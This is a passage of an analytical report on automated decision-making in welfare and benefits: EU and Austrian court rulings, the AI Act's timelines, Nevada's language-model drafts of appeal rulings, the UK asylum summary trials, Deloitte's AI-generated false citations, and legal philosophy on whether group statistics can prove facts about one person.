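3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

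The bank's employees matter only to the third condition. If they had often granted loans to people with low scores, the score would have had much less effect. They nearly always followed it, which helped to show that the score was the decision.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could have avoided Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

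The SCHUFA judgment was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court left German judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. Regulators have since applied the ruling to other companies. In September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports.

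### An agency whose staff nearly always follow the score

If a benefit agency buys risk scores from a supplier and its staff refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the supplier's calculation is a decision, as in the SCHUFA case, where the customer was a lender. The calculation is unlawful unless legislation authorises it and includes the required safeguards.

The ruling formally covers a credit agency that sends a score to a third party, so a welfare agency that calculates its own scores is in a slightly different position. The worry that nobody could explain the score is weaker if the agency has the model. But the concern about avoiding Article 22 applies just as much when one team in the agency calculates the score and another makes the decision. Hamburg's data protection authority has discussed what the ruling means more generally for AI systems that prepare decisions, according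 to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

The CJEU gave no percentage for how often staff must follow a score before it counts as a decision. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff are approving flags without checking them. If 95 in 100 flags are correct, careful reviewers will confirm about 95. But in the invented example, the agency had overpaid only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged claimants. Reviewers who confirmed 95 per cent of those 6,700 flags would establish 6,365 debts, at least 4,565 of them wrong. The agency therefore can't tell much from the rate of agreement unless it also knows how often the flags are right.

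The CJEU's ruling does not bind HMRC, but HMRC's first rollout, in which it stopped payments in every case it opened, shows what a clear breach might look like. The regulation's definition of profiling includes analysing a person's location or movements, and a measure such as a suspension can count as a decision. An EU agency that suspended payments in every case it opened would find it hard to show that its staff had made the decisions.

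The Dutch risk model, which only selected files for an employee to check, is a harder case. The score probably isn't a decision if nothing happens to the claimant until that check is complete, but there is a good argument that it is one if selection also holds up a payment the family needs.

### Austria's job seekers

A case about Austria's public employment service, the AMS, is the closest a court has come to applying the ruling to welfare. The service's software, AMAS, used nine kinds of data, including age, gender, health and caring responsibilities, to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work and sort them into high, medium and low groups. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support on offer but not expensive specialised training.

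The AMS began piloting the system at the end of 2018, and in August 2020 the data protection authority banned it with effect from January 2021. The AMS won its first appeal. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's highest administrative court ordered a new assessment. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025.

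The judges accepted that the advisers had a real role. Advisers interviewed each job seeker before assessing them and had the authority, and sometimes the duty, to depart from the score. The software couldn't overwrite their corrections, and the AMS monitored whether they routinely accepted its results. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that the AMS had given clear instructions and set up controls, and that nothing suggested the advisers would let the score determine the outcome.

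These safeguards were much better than those available to the officer in Deanna Amato's case or HMRC's temporary staff. An adviser who has interviewed someone has information that the software lacks. But the reasons PPC Land quotes concern what advisers could and were supposed to do, not how often they changed a score during the pilot. That figure may no longer exist. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020. He doesn't plan to revive the system, partly because "today one would probably use AI".

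The case also concerned support rather than money. In *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the highest administrative court, separated the advice from decisions on unemployment benefit and noted that nobody had a legal right to a particular support measure. A score that led an agency to refuse or reclaim a benefit would affect the person's rights more directly, so an agency could not safely assume that the same arrangements would satisfy a court.

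### What the agency must explain

When Article 22 applies, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her poorly. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

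The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. A complex formula would be of little use to most people. It may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company can't use business secrecy to withhold information from a regulator or court, which must then weigh the interests on both sides.

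National courts are still working out what credit agencies must disclose. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain why one person's data had produced a score of 85.96 per cent, instead of describing its method in general terms. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that in June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court overturned an order to disclose the general economic statistics a credit agency uses in its calculation, ruling that they are not personal data on their own.

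This kind of explanation would have been useful in the benefit cases. If the Australian department had told Amato how it worked out her fortnightly income, she could have seen the mistake immediately. Toeslagen would have had to change its system to comply, because even its own reviewers couldn't see what had produced a score. But the right applies only to automated decisions. An agency whose staff really make the decisions doesn't owe this explanation under Article 22, although national law may require it to give reasons.

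### The AI Act's duties for benefit systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills some of this gap. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and state how accurate the system is. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

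The agency must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell claimants that it is using the system. A public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Under Article 86, a person can ask the agency to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies when the agency bases its decision on the system's output, even if an employee signs the decision.

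The Act does not cover much of the software in the earlier cases. It applies to systems that infer their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees would probably fall outside it, while the self-learning Dutch model would count as AI. It is less clear whether a score that only selects claims for checking "assesses eligibility". Suppliers can claim an exemption for some preparatory tools, but not for those that profile people.

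These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), published nine days before that date, postponed most of them because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act's right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act's duties for new benefit systems | 2 December 2027 |
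| AI Act's duties for benefit systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems don't apply until December 2027. The transitional provision also exempts older systems from nearly the whole Act until they change significantly or the 2030 deadline arrives. Claimants will probably struggle to use the right against a benefit agency before December 2027, and in many cases before 2030.

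Article 22 may also change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's governments agreed their position on amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing text remains the law.

### What the rules don't settle

These rules govern who or what makes a decision, how the agency explains it and how staff supervise the software. National law still determines which facts justify a debt, who has to prove them and how convincing the evidence must be.

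Suppose a country passed a law that let its benefit agency calculate debts automatically from averaged income, with a right to human intervention and appeal. A claimant who asked for a person to look at the case might get an official working from the same average and instructions. The best legal argument against the scheme would be that averaging is not an appropriate statistical procedure for people whose pay varies. A court might well agree, given how few Australian recipients had steady pay. But a duty to minimise errors doesn't require a system to be right more often than wrong, so the software in the invented example could be the best available and still be wrong about 73 per cent of the people it flags.

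The principle that personal data must be accurate may help at a later stage. A record that a claim has a 27 per cent chance of being wrong can be accurate even if the claimant owes nothing. If the agency then records that it overpaid that person €900, the record is false and the person can demand a correction, though they may need the same old payslips to get it.

An agency that wants to avoid Article 22 can put an employee between the score and the claimant, with written instructions to think independently. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder because the court looked at what happens in practice. The regulation also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so the agency should have to show that its staff really decide. Useful evidence would include how long they spend on a case, what they look at besides the score, and how often they reject a flag compared with how often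 flags are wrong.

Even winning a case under Article 22 might change little for the claimant, because the court might only send the case back to a person, who could reach the same result from the same record.

Article 22 also does not limit what the law can require once a person has checked the facts. A Dutch official who had properly examined a family's file could still have demanded the whole year's benefit back.

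## Nevada's unemployment appeals: a language model drafts the decision

Nevada's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), is introducing software that uses a Google large language model to draft its rulings on appeals. The model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A state employee has to approve every draft, so DETR can offer the same defence as HMRC, that people make the decisions. But HMRC's staff had a travel record that seemed to contradict a claim, whereas Nevada's employees receive a complete draft ruling that already states the facts and applies the law to them.

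### From the hearing to the draft

When someone appeals against a decision on their benefit, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, usually by video. Both sides give evidence, and the referee issues a written ruling within 30 days. The new process, as described in Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* from September 2024, changes what happens after the hearing:

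1. The agency feeds a transcript of the hearing and the documents in the case into the software.
2. The software finds relevant passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals.
3. The model drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the benefit.
4. The referee signs the draft or revises it. If the referee disagrees with it, DETR investigates why.

The second step, retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent a law, but it can still misstate the evidence even when it retrieves the right law.

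A committee of officials is supposed to check the system for bias and invented content, weekly at first and then quarterly. Google may not use the confidential data for other purposes. Claimants don't have to consent, according to *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* in The Nevada Independent. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in the same publication, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll writes that it is unclear whether the agency will even tell them. The EU's AI Act will require benefit agencies in the EU to tell claimants.

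### The backlog and the five-minute ruling

DETR wanted the software because the pandemic had overwhelmed the agency. Weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, and more than 40,000 appeals were waiting when Christopher Sewell became director in 2023. The backlog had fallen to about 10,000 by June 2024, when the project became public, and to fewer than 5,000 by that September. State officials approved the contract with Google only in August, so the agency had cleared most of the backlog without the tool.

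In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, the agency's technology administrator, Carl Stanfield, said that a ruling took a referee three hours on average and would take the software five minutes.

In May 2025 Stanfield described the tool as already working. He told Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the software took two minutes and the referee took another three to five to check the result. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for a technology award, claimed that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75 per cent and that decisions were more consistent, but it gave no accuracy figure.

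The Nevada Independent's later story, which AP (2026) carried on 10 March 2026, is hard to reconcile with those claims. It reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, and that the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals but planned to start using it within weeks. Sewell said that teaching it to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The agency had spent $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million budget. It may have run a limited trial in 2025, but if so, its award entry described that trial as normal operation. Driscoll's column relies on the March story but describes the tool as rolled out.

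The agency now expects human review to take 10 to 30 minutes. Adding five minutes for drafting brings the total to 15 to 35 minutes, which saves more than two hours on a ruling that would take three hours to write but saves nothing on a simple one that a referee can write in 10 or 15 minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency would get its savings only "if the review is very cursory". That is true of the longest cases, though it is too strong for a typical three-hour ruling. A hearing can last five hours, which at normal speaking speed produces a transcript of about 45,000 words. Nobody can check a draft against that in 30 minutes, so the referee has to rely on memory.

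### A draft that looks like a finding of fact

A language model produces sentences such as "The claimant missed a shift on 14 March", which already have the form of a finding of fact, whereas a risk score is a number that an official has to turn into a decision. The sentence looks the same whether three witnesses supported it or none did, and it comes with no percentage or visible assumption. The errors also vary from case to case, so a claimant who gets one ruling overturned has shown very little about the next. In Australia, by contrast, averaged incomes came from a simple rule, and once tribunal members knew the rule they could see that it was wrong in the same way each time.

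In an invented case, a warehouse dismisses a woman for missing a shift after a written warning, and the agency denies her benefits for misconduct. At the hearing, the referee asks her about the shift on 14 March. She says her son was in hospital that month and she may have missed a shift, but she would have to check. Her manager was away that day and can only say that her name was on the rota.

Nobody has yet established that the claimant was absent. The referee could ask for the clocking-in records. If there are none, the case depends on who has the burden of proof. Employers in the United States usually have to prove misconduct, so she should probably win.

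The software's draft reads: "The claimant missed a shift on 14 March after a written warning. This was misconduct." It drops the woman's "may have" and turns her vague remark about a month into a statement about a specific day. The draft cites the right law and its conclusion follows from the facts as stated, so a referee who checks it for legal or logical mistakes won't find any. To catch the error, the referee has to remember the woman's answer or look it up, and nothing in the draft suggests doing so.

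Errors like this can also favour the claimant, who may have to repay the benefit later. If an invented fact goes against the claimant, a court may not be able to correct it once a referee has signed the decision. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own.

A model can get almost every sentence right and still produce many faulty rulings. If a draft contains 20 statements of fact and each has a 99.5 per cent chance of being right, about one draft in ten will contain at least one false statement.

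### How often the text is wrong

Nevada's contract requires a success rate of 90 per cent, where success means that state workers judge the draft decision to be correct. This measures only the outcome, so a draft can count as a success even if it contains a false fact. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and missed some of the documents. Sewell says the agency has fixed both problems.

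Nevada's chief information officer, Timothy Galluzi, gave the news site StateScoop a far higher accuracy figure, 99.99 per cent, for a tool that prescreens unemployment claims, with two senior analysts making the final decision. To support that figure with reasonable confidence, the state would need to check about 30,000 claims and find no errors.

Britain has published better evidence, though for asylum claims, not benefits. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) covers two eight-week trials in 2024, in which decision makers logged 334 cases with the tool and a comparison group logged 95 without it. Specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete.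 If the 334 cases include only those whose summaries passed this check, the specialists removed about 33 summaries.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. But governments can keep using an older model for years. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the Home Office's asylum tool still used GPT-4o when it went into regular use in April 2026.

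The most relevant test for Nevada concerned unemployment claims in Colorado. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios using Colorado's training materials for its staff. In some, the claimant was clearly eligible or clearly ineligible. In others, they left out a fact that the law required, so the right answer was that nobody could decide the claim yet. They gave four leading AI platforms the relevant statutes and official guidance.

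When a fact was missing, the platforms recognised this only 15 per cent of the time on average, and otherwise decided the case anyway. In one scenario, an employer dismissed a worker for using a drug without a prescription at work, and the law sets five conditions for such cases. The models decided correctly when the scenario covered all five, but still gave a decision after the researchers removed one. The case of the woman who "may have missed a shift" also lacks a necessary fact, and the correct response is to ask for it.

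Instructing the models to withhold a decision when information was missing made them refuse to decide clear cases too. A checklist method worked better. The model lists what the law requires, compares each requirement with the facts in the file, and decides only if every requirement has support. Otherwise it reports what is missing. This method was right in 89 per cent of all the scenarios. The scenarios were short written summaries, though, and a real hearing with contradictory witnesses is harder.

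### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The British trials found that the tool made no difference to the quality of decisions. Quality checkers approved a similar proportion of the decisions sampled from each group. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the trials couldn't show whether a decision maker would notice a bad one. None of the 11 people interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people often don't notice such influence.

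Only 26 people answered the survey after the first trial, and 23 per cent of users, about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news service Context that half the caseworkers testing the tool complained of wrong information in its summaries. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, so users had to search it to check a statement.

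In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. The minister, Alex Norris, replied that staff must read all the evidence before deciding, and that the department regularly checks quality and is setting up ways to report errors (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He didn't mention having specialists check each summary first, as they did in the trials. Open Rights Group objects that nobody requires caseworkers to compare the summary with the source.

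If caseworkers read every transcript in full, they should notice most serious errors. But then it is less clear how the tool saves 23 minutes a case, or 32 per cent of the time they spent reviewing transcripts. The Home Office says the saving comes from summaries helping people pick up a case again after a break. That is plausible, but a caseworker refreshing her memory from a summary is also less likely to notice errors in it.

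*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to American food benefits, summarises a randomised trial in social services in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Afane and colleagues cite research in which people could spot and override a wrong recommendation, but only if the system clearly signalled its uncertainty. Nevada's system would need to mark doubtful facts in its drafts for this to help.

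A referee is in a better position than most of the reviewers in the earlier cases because she heard the witnesses herself. The officer who decided Deanna Amato's debt had never spoken to Amato. In Michigan, staff had often applied the same logic trees as the software, and the agency's interim review of the cases they had handled reversed 47.5 per cent of the findings. The referee's advantage shrinks if she has held a dozen other hearings before the draft arrives.

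Suppose Nevada's software drafts 1,000 rulings and 100 of them are wrong, as the contract allows. If referees correct half of these and introduce no errors into the others, 50 of the 1,000 rulings issued, or 5 per cent, are wrong. The tool then improves accuracy only if referees working alone get more than 5 per cent wrong, and DETR would have to measure their error rate separately.

The disagreements the agency has promised to investigate could help it estimate how many errors referees miss. If referees change only 2 per cent of drafts when 10 per cent are wrong, at least four in five errors go uncorrected. The agency could test this more directly by giving referees some closed cases with deliberate mistakes in the drafts and counting how many they find.

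### The case for the tools

Delay also harms people. Someone who wins an appeal after eight months may already have lost their home. If a tool let the same number of referees decide twice as many cases, a slightly higher error rate might be worth accepting, provided that claimants could still get the mistakes corrected.

People also make many errors in this work. Afane and colleagues quote a claims processor in California who still referred questions to senior colleagues because he had "only been here 17 years". Two referees can hear similar evidence and rule differently. A tool that drafts every ruling from the same instructions might reduce such differences, and Nevada DETR claims greater consistency as one of the benefits. A draft can also mention a document that a tired referee has forgotten.

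Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the U.S. Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only after establishing that the tools are "as good as or better than a human". The test is sensible, but agencies rarely know how often their own staff are wrong. Consistency isn't enough to show that a tool is accurate, because Robodebt applied its averaging rule very consistently and still calculated debts wrongly.

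A safer use is to have the model look for missing facts before the hearing. New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects more complete information at the start of a claim. If the software wrongly flags a fact as missing, the claimant has to answer an unnecessary question. In the warehouse example, such a tool might have led the agency to request the clocking-in records before anyone had to rely on the woman's memory.

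### The quotation that wasn't in Amato's case

In 2025, reviewers in Australia missed an invented passage about Amato's case. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

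Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found that a Deloitte report cited works that didn't exist, according to SightsIn Plus. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she hadn't written them. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. A journalist told the department that Deloitte had used the article to support principles of software design, while Carney was arguing against making benefits too conditional.

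The report quoted "Justice Davis" as ruling in Amato's case that the burden "rests on the decision-maker" and that entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". The judge's name is Davies, and she didn't write those words. Emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law show that the journalist pointed this out in August. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders, which don't have that many paragraphs. It also cited the case three times under the number of an unrelated migration case.

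The false quotation was plausible because it resembled what Amato's lawyers had argued. But the Commonwealth had conceded the case, and the judge never ruled on the burden of proof. Carney and the minister had publicly disagreed about what the orders meant for the burden of proof. The quotation made it look as if the judge had settled the question, in a report meant to help a department comply with the law.

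In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that just before publication its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the Amato case that they had already prepared, and to complete and format citations. They used ChatGPT and the firm's own MyAssist, which runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Deloitte attributed the false citations to these tools. It didn't say outright that they had also produced the false quotation, but it later corrected the Amato summary, and the quotation most likely came from using AI to shorten it.

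Deloitte's staff had been trained to check AI output against its sources, and they corrected some errors but missed others. Three days before delivery, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting faults, including broken links in 11 footnotes and page numbers on the wrong line, but evidently nobody had compared the quotation with the court's orders.

On 8 September DEWR (2025) demanded the return of the final payment, A$97,587.11, and complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte refunded the money, CFO Dive reported. In October Deloitte's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter to the department and accepted that staff hadn't followed the proper review processes (Deloitte, 2025).

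The revised report dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). DEWR replaced it with a further corrected version in February 2026, according to the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations. This may be true of a review that mostly analysed computer code, but it would rarely hold for a benefit ruling, where a single false sentence about a missed shift can decide the case.

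The mistakes were discovered because the report was public and a specialist who knew the literature read it. Far fewer people read an unemployment ruling. The claimant is most likely to notice a false statement about what she said at the hearing, and she may not know that software drafted the ruling.

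## Whether a statistic about a group can prove a fact about one person

A referee in Nevada can check a doubtful sentence against the transcript, but a statistic can be correct and still leave open whether a particular claimant owes anything. In the invented example at the start, only 27 per cent of the flagged people had been overpaid, so a flag alone fell well short of showing that an overpayment was "more likely than not". Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether even a figure as high as 99 per cent could prove a case against one person.

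### The rodeo and the bus

In *The Probable and the Provable*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, so he loses if the civil standard of proof requires only a probability above 0.5. Cohen thought this plainly unjust. He added that the organisers could then win against everyone else too, and collect 1,000 admission fees although 499 people had already paid.

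Later writers made the odds more extreme. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version in which only ten of 1,000 people at a stadium bought tickets. A man picked at random from the crowd is 99 per cent likely to have got in without paying, yet most people still resist finding him liable. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos were misleading one time in a hundred.

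The other standard example is a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could say only that the bus was long and wide. One company held the licence for the bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus leaving at 12.45 on a half-hour trip. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled against her because a private or chartered bus could also have used the street. The judges wrote that at most "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her account, and that proof requires evidence that makes the court actually believe it.

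Philosophers usually discuss a simplified case in which the Blue Bus Company owns 70 per cent of the buses in a town, a bus causes harm, and nobody saw whose it was. Courts generally won't hold the company liable on the basis of its market share alone. They will if a witness says the bus was blue, even if such witnesses are right only 70 per cent of the time. The risk of error is the same in both cases, so anyone who defends the courts has to find some other difference between the two kinds of evidence.

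### Evidence that the event itself produced

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thought the difference was causal. In her version, a taxi causes the accident, and Red Cab runs six of the ten cabs in town. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain why one of them crashed. The figure of six in ten has no such connection with the accident, so a court that relied on it could reach the right answer only by luck.

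Thomson accepted some statistical evidence about individuals. If an employer's workforce looks very different from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so the statistic is evidence about the applicant's own case.

Her account explains well what was wrong with Deanna Amato's debt. A driver who sees a taxi coming at her has causally connected evidence that a taxi hit her, but not that the taxi was red. Similarly, Amato's wages produced the tax office's total of $24,811, so the total was good evidence of what she earned in the year but no evidence of what she earned in any one fortnight.

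Thomson admitted that it is very hard to say why the causal link should matter so much. It doesn't always make evidence more reliable, since witnesses are often wrong. Martin Smith raises another difficulty in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* A witness may be lying to damage the bus company, in which case the bus didn't cause her testimony, but a court with no reason to suspect this still acts properly in believing her. Thomson's answer would be that the court need only think the link more likely than not to exist, which brings probability back in. Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just Probabilities*, argues that standards of proof are probability thresholds, but that nobody can work out the relevant probabilities from statistics alone.

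### Evidence that would have been the same anyway

Enoch and colleagues call evidence "sensitive" if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so. But the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70 per cent of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still have found against it.

They compare this with a lottery. Someone with one ticket in a million doesn't know that she has lost, however bad the odds. If she then reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, although newspapers sometimes print mistakes.

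Unusually, they then deny that the law should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose, for their own children, between a legal system that convicts only on philosophically respectable evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

Enoch and colleagues distrust statistics on practical grounds, because relying on them can weaken people's incentive to follow the rules. If a court will convict a man outside the stadium because 98 per cent of the crowd didn't pay, buying a ticket won't protect him, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. The same argument applies to benefits. Amato reported her income every fortnight, and the department charged her as if she had reported it wrongly. Claimants who expect to be treated like others of their age and occupation whatever they report have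 less reason to report carefully. But Enoch and colleagues accept that they have no practical objection to relying on statistics where it doesn't harm incentives.

Smith's main counterexample is a riot. A hundred people carry televisions out of a shop, one of them has paid, and the police stop a man called Joe with a television. Suppose Joe is guilty, and took it on impulse when he saw the looting. Had he not stolen it, he would have gone home empty-handed and there would be no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but convicting him on it still seems wrong. Worse, if Joe is the one who paid, the same evidence isn't sensitive, so a court can't apply the test without first deciding whether he is guilty. This is a serious objection to sensitivity as a standard of proof, but a weaker objection to the point about incentives, because a shopper who knows the court will convict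 anyone with a television has no legal reason to pay.

### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith proposes a different test, under which a court should find against someone only if, given the evidence, their innocence would need explaining. If a witness says that the bus was blue and it wasn't, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied, she misread the colour, or another company had copied the logo. If the evidence is only that 90 per cent of the buses are blue, no such explanation is needed when this one turns out not to be. A court can apply this test using the evidence in front of it, which it can't do with sensitivity.

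A payslip can usually prove what someone earned in a fortnight, because a wrong payslip implies a payroll error or a forgery. An averaged income is not proof of this kind, because it can differ from actual earnings without any such error. If a student averaged $949.05 a fortnight over a year but earned $250 in one fortnight, working fewer hours would be enough to explain the difference.

HMRC's travel records are a harder case. When they wrongly suggested that a parent had emigrated, there was always some explanation, such as a cancelled trip, so on Smith's test they look like the right kind of evidence. Yet most of the families turned out to be eligible. Smith accepts that if many different things could have interfered with the evidence, it can pass his test and still leave the conclusion improbable. He therefore proposes using the test alongside a probability threshold, not in place of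 one.

Smith also acknowledges that his test conflicts with some criminal convictions. Police sometimes find a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database. Two people can match by coincidence, which needs no special explanation, so his test would block a conviction based on the match alone, however small the chance of coincidence. He doesn't decide whether this counts against the convictions or against his test, and he doesn't explain why the law should require errors to be explainable.

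### The case for relying on probability

In *Legal Probabilism*, Hedden and Colyvan (2019) defend the view that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. Smith, a critic, sets out their reasoning in *Against Legal Probabilism*. If the estimated probabilities are accurate across many cases, a court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 95 per cent will be right about at least 95 per cent of the people it convicts. A court that refuses good statistics will make more mistakes. On this view, the reluctance to find against the gatecrasher may be an intuition with no principle behind it.

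Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, makes the same argument about buses. If the only reasonable estimate is that the company is 80 per cent likely to be responsible, a verdict for the injured person is less likely to be unjust than a verdict for the company. Lewis Ross goes further, arguing that justice sometimes demands a decision based on bare statistics in civil cases. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), one of them an English judge, argue more modestly that the laws of probability keep fact-finding coherent, but they don't claim that probability calculations are necessary or sufficient for it.

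These writers are right that an unreliable witness shouldn't automatically beat a good statistic. But Smith has a strong reply that develops Cohen's remark about the 1,000 fees. If Joe's conviction is permissible, so are the convictions of the other 99 people with televisions, because the evidence against each is identical. The court would then knowingly punish one person who had paid. All legal systems convict some innocent people by mistake, but they don't normally choose a method that makes this certain in advance.

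Benefit agencies act against everyone a system flags, so the problem can seem less far-fetched there than in a lawsuit, where nobody sues the whole stadium. If an agency sends demands to 10,000 flagged people and 99 per cent of the flags are right, it can expect about 100 of those people to owe nothing. Some people will find this tolerable because a repayment demand is less serious than a conviction for theft, especially if the mistakes are easy to correct.

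The argument from accuracy also depends on correctly measured probabilities, and Smith notes that there is no particular reason to assume we have them. To test a score, an agency has to find out the truth in a sample of cases some other way. If Michigan had trained and tested a score on its automatic fraud findings, the score could have matched them perfectly and still been nearly always wrong, because the agency later reversed 93 per cent of the findings it first reviewed.

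### One claimant, several rates

Even correct statistics may not give a single probability for a particular person. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the proportion of people who have been overpaid differs from group to group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

In an invented example, a claimant is a student with a casual job who worked full time until a few months ago. A benefit agency has thoroughly checked all its past cases and knows the following.

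| Group she belongs to | People | Overpaid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual workers | 1,000 | 550 | 55 per cent |
| Students | 2,000 | 240 | 12 per cent |
| Students with casual jobs | 200 | 60 | 30 per cent |
| Students with casual jobs who recently worked full time | 50 | 30 | 60 per cent |

Correct overpayment rates for different groups can support different conclusions about the same person. If a woman is both a casual worker and a student, she was probably overpaid based on the rate for casual workers, but almost certainly wasn't based on the rate for students. Each further detail about her may change the answer again.

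The agency could use the narrowest group that fits her, but narrow groups are small. Taken as a sample, 30 people out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 46 to 74 per cent, so the agency can't be confident that the true rate is above half. If the description also included her employer and shifts, it might fit only her. The rate would then be either 0 or 100 per cent, and the agency would have to find out which.

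The designers of a risk model choose which characteristics to include, so two models can each be accurate on average and give the same person different scores. When Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, removed nationality from its model in 2018, foreign parents' scores could change even though their claims had not.

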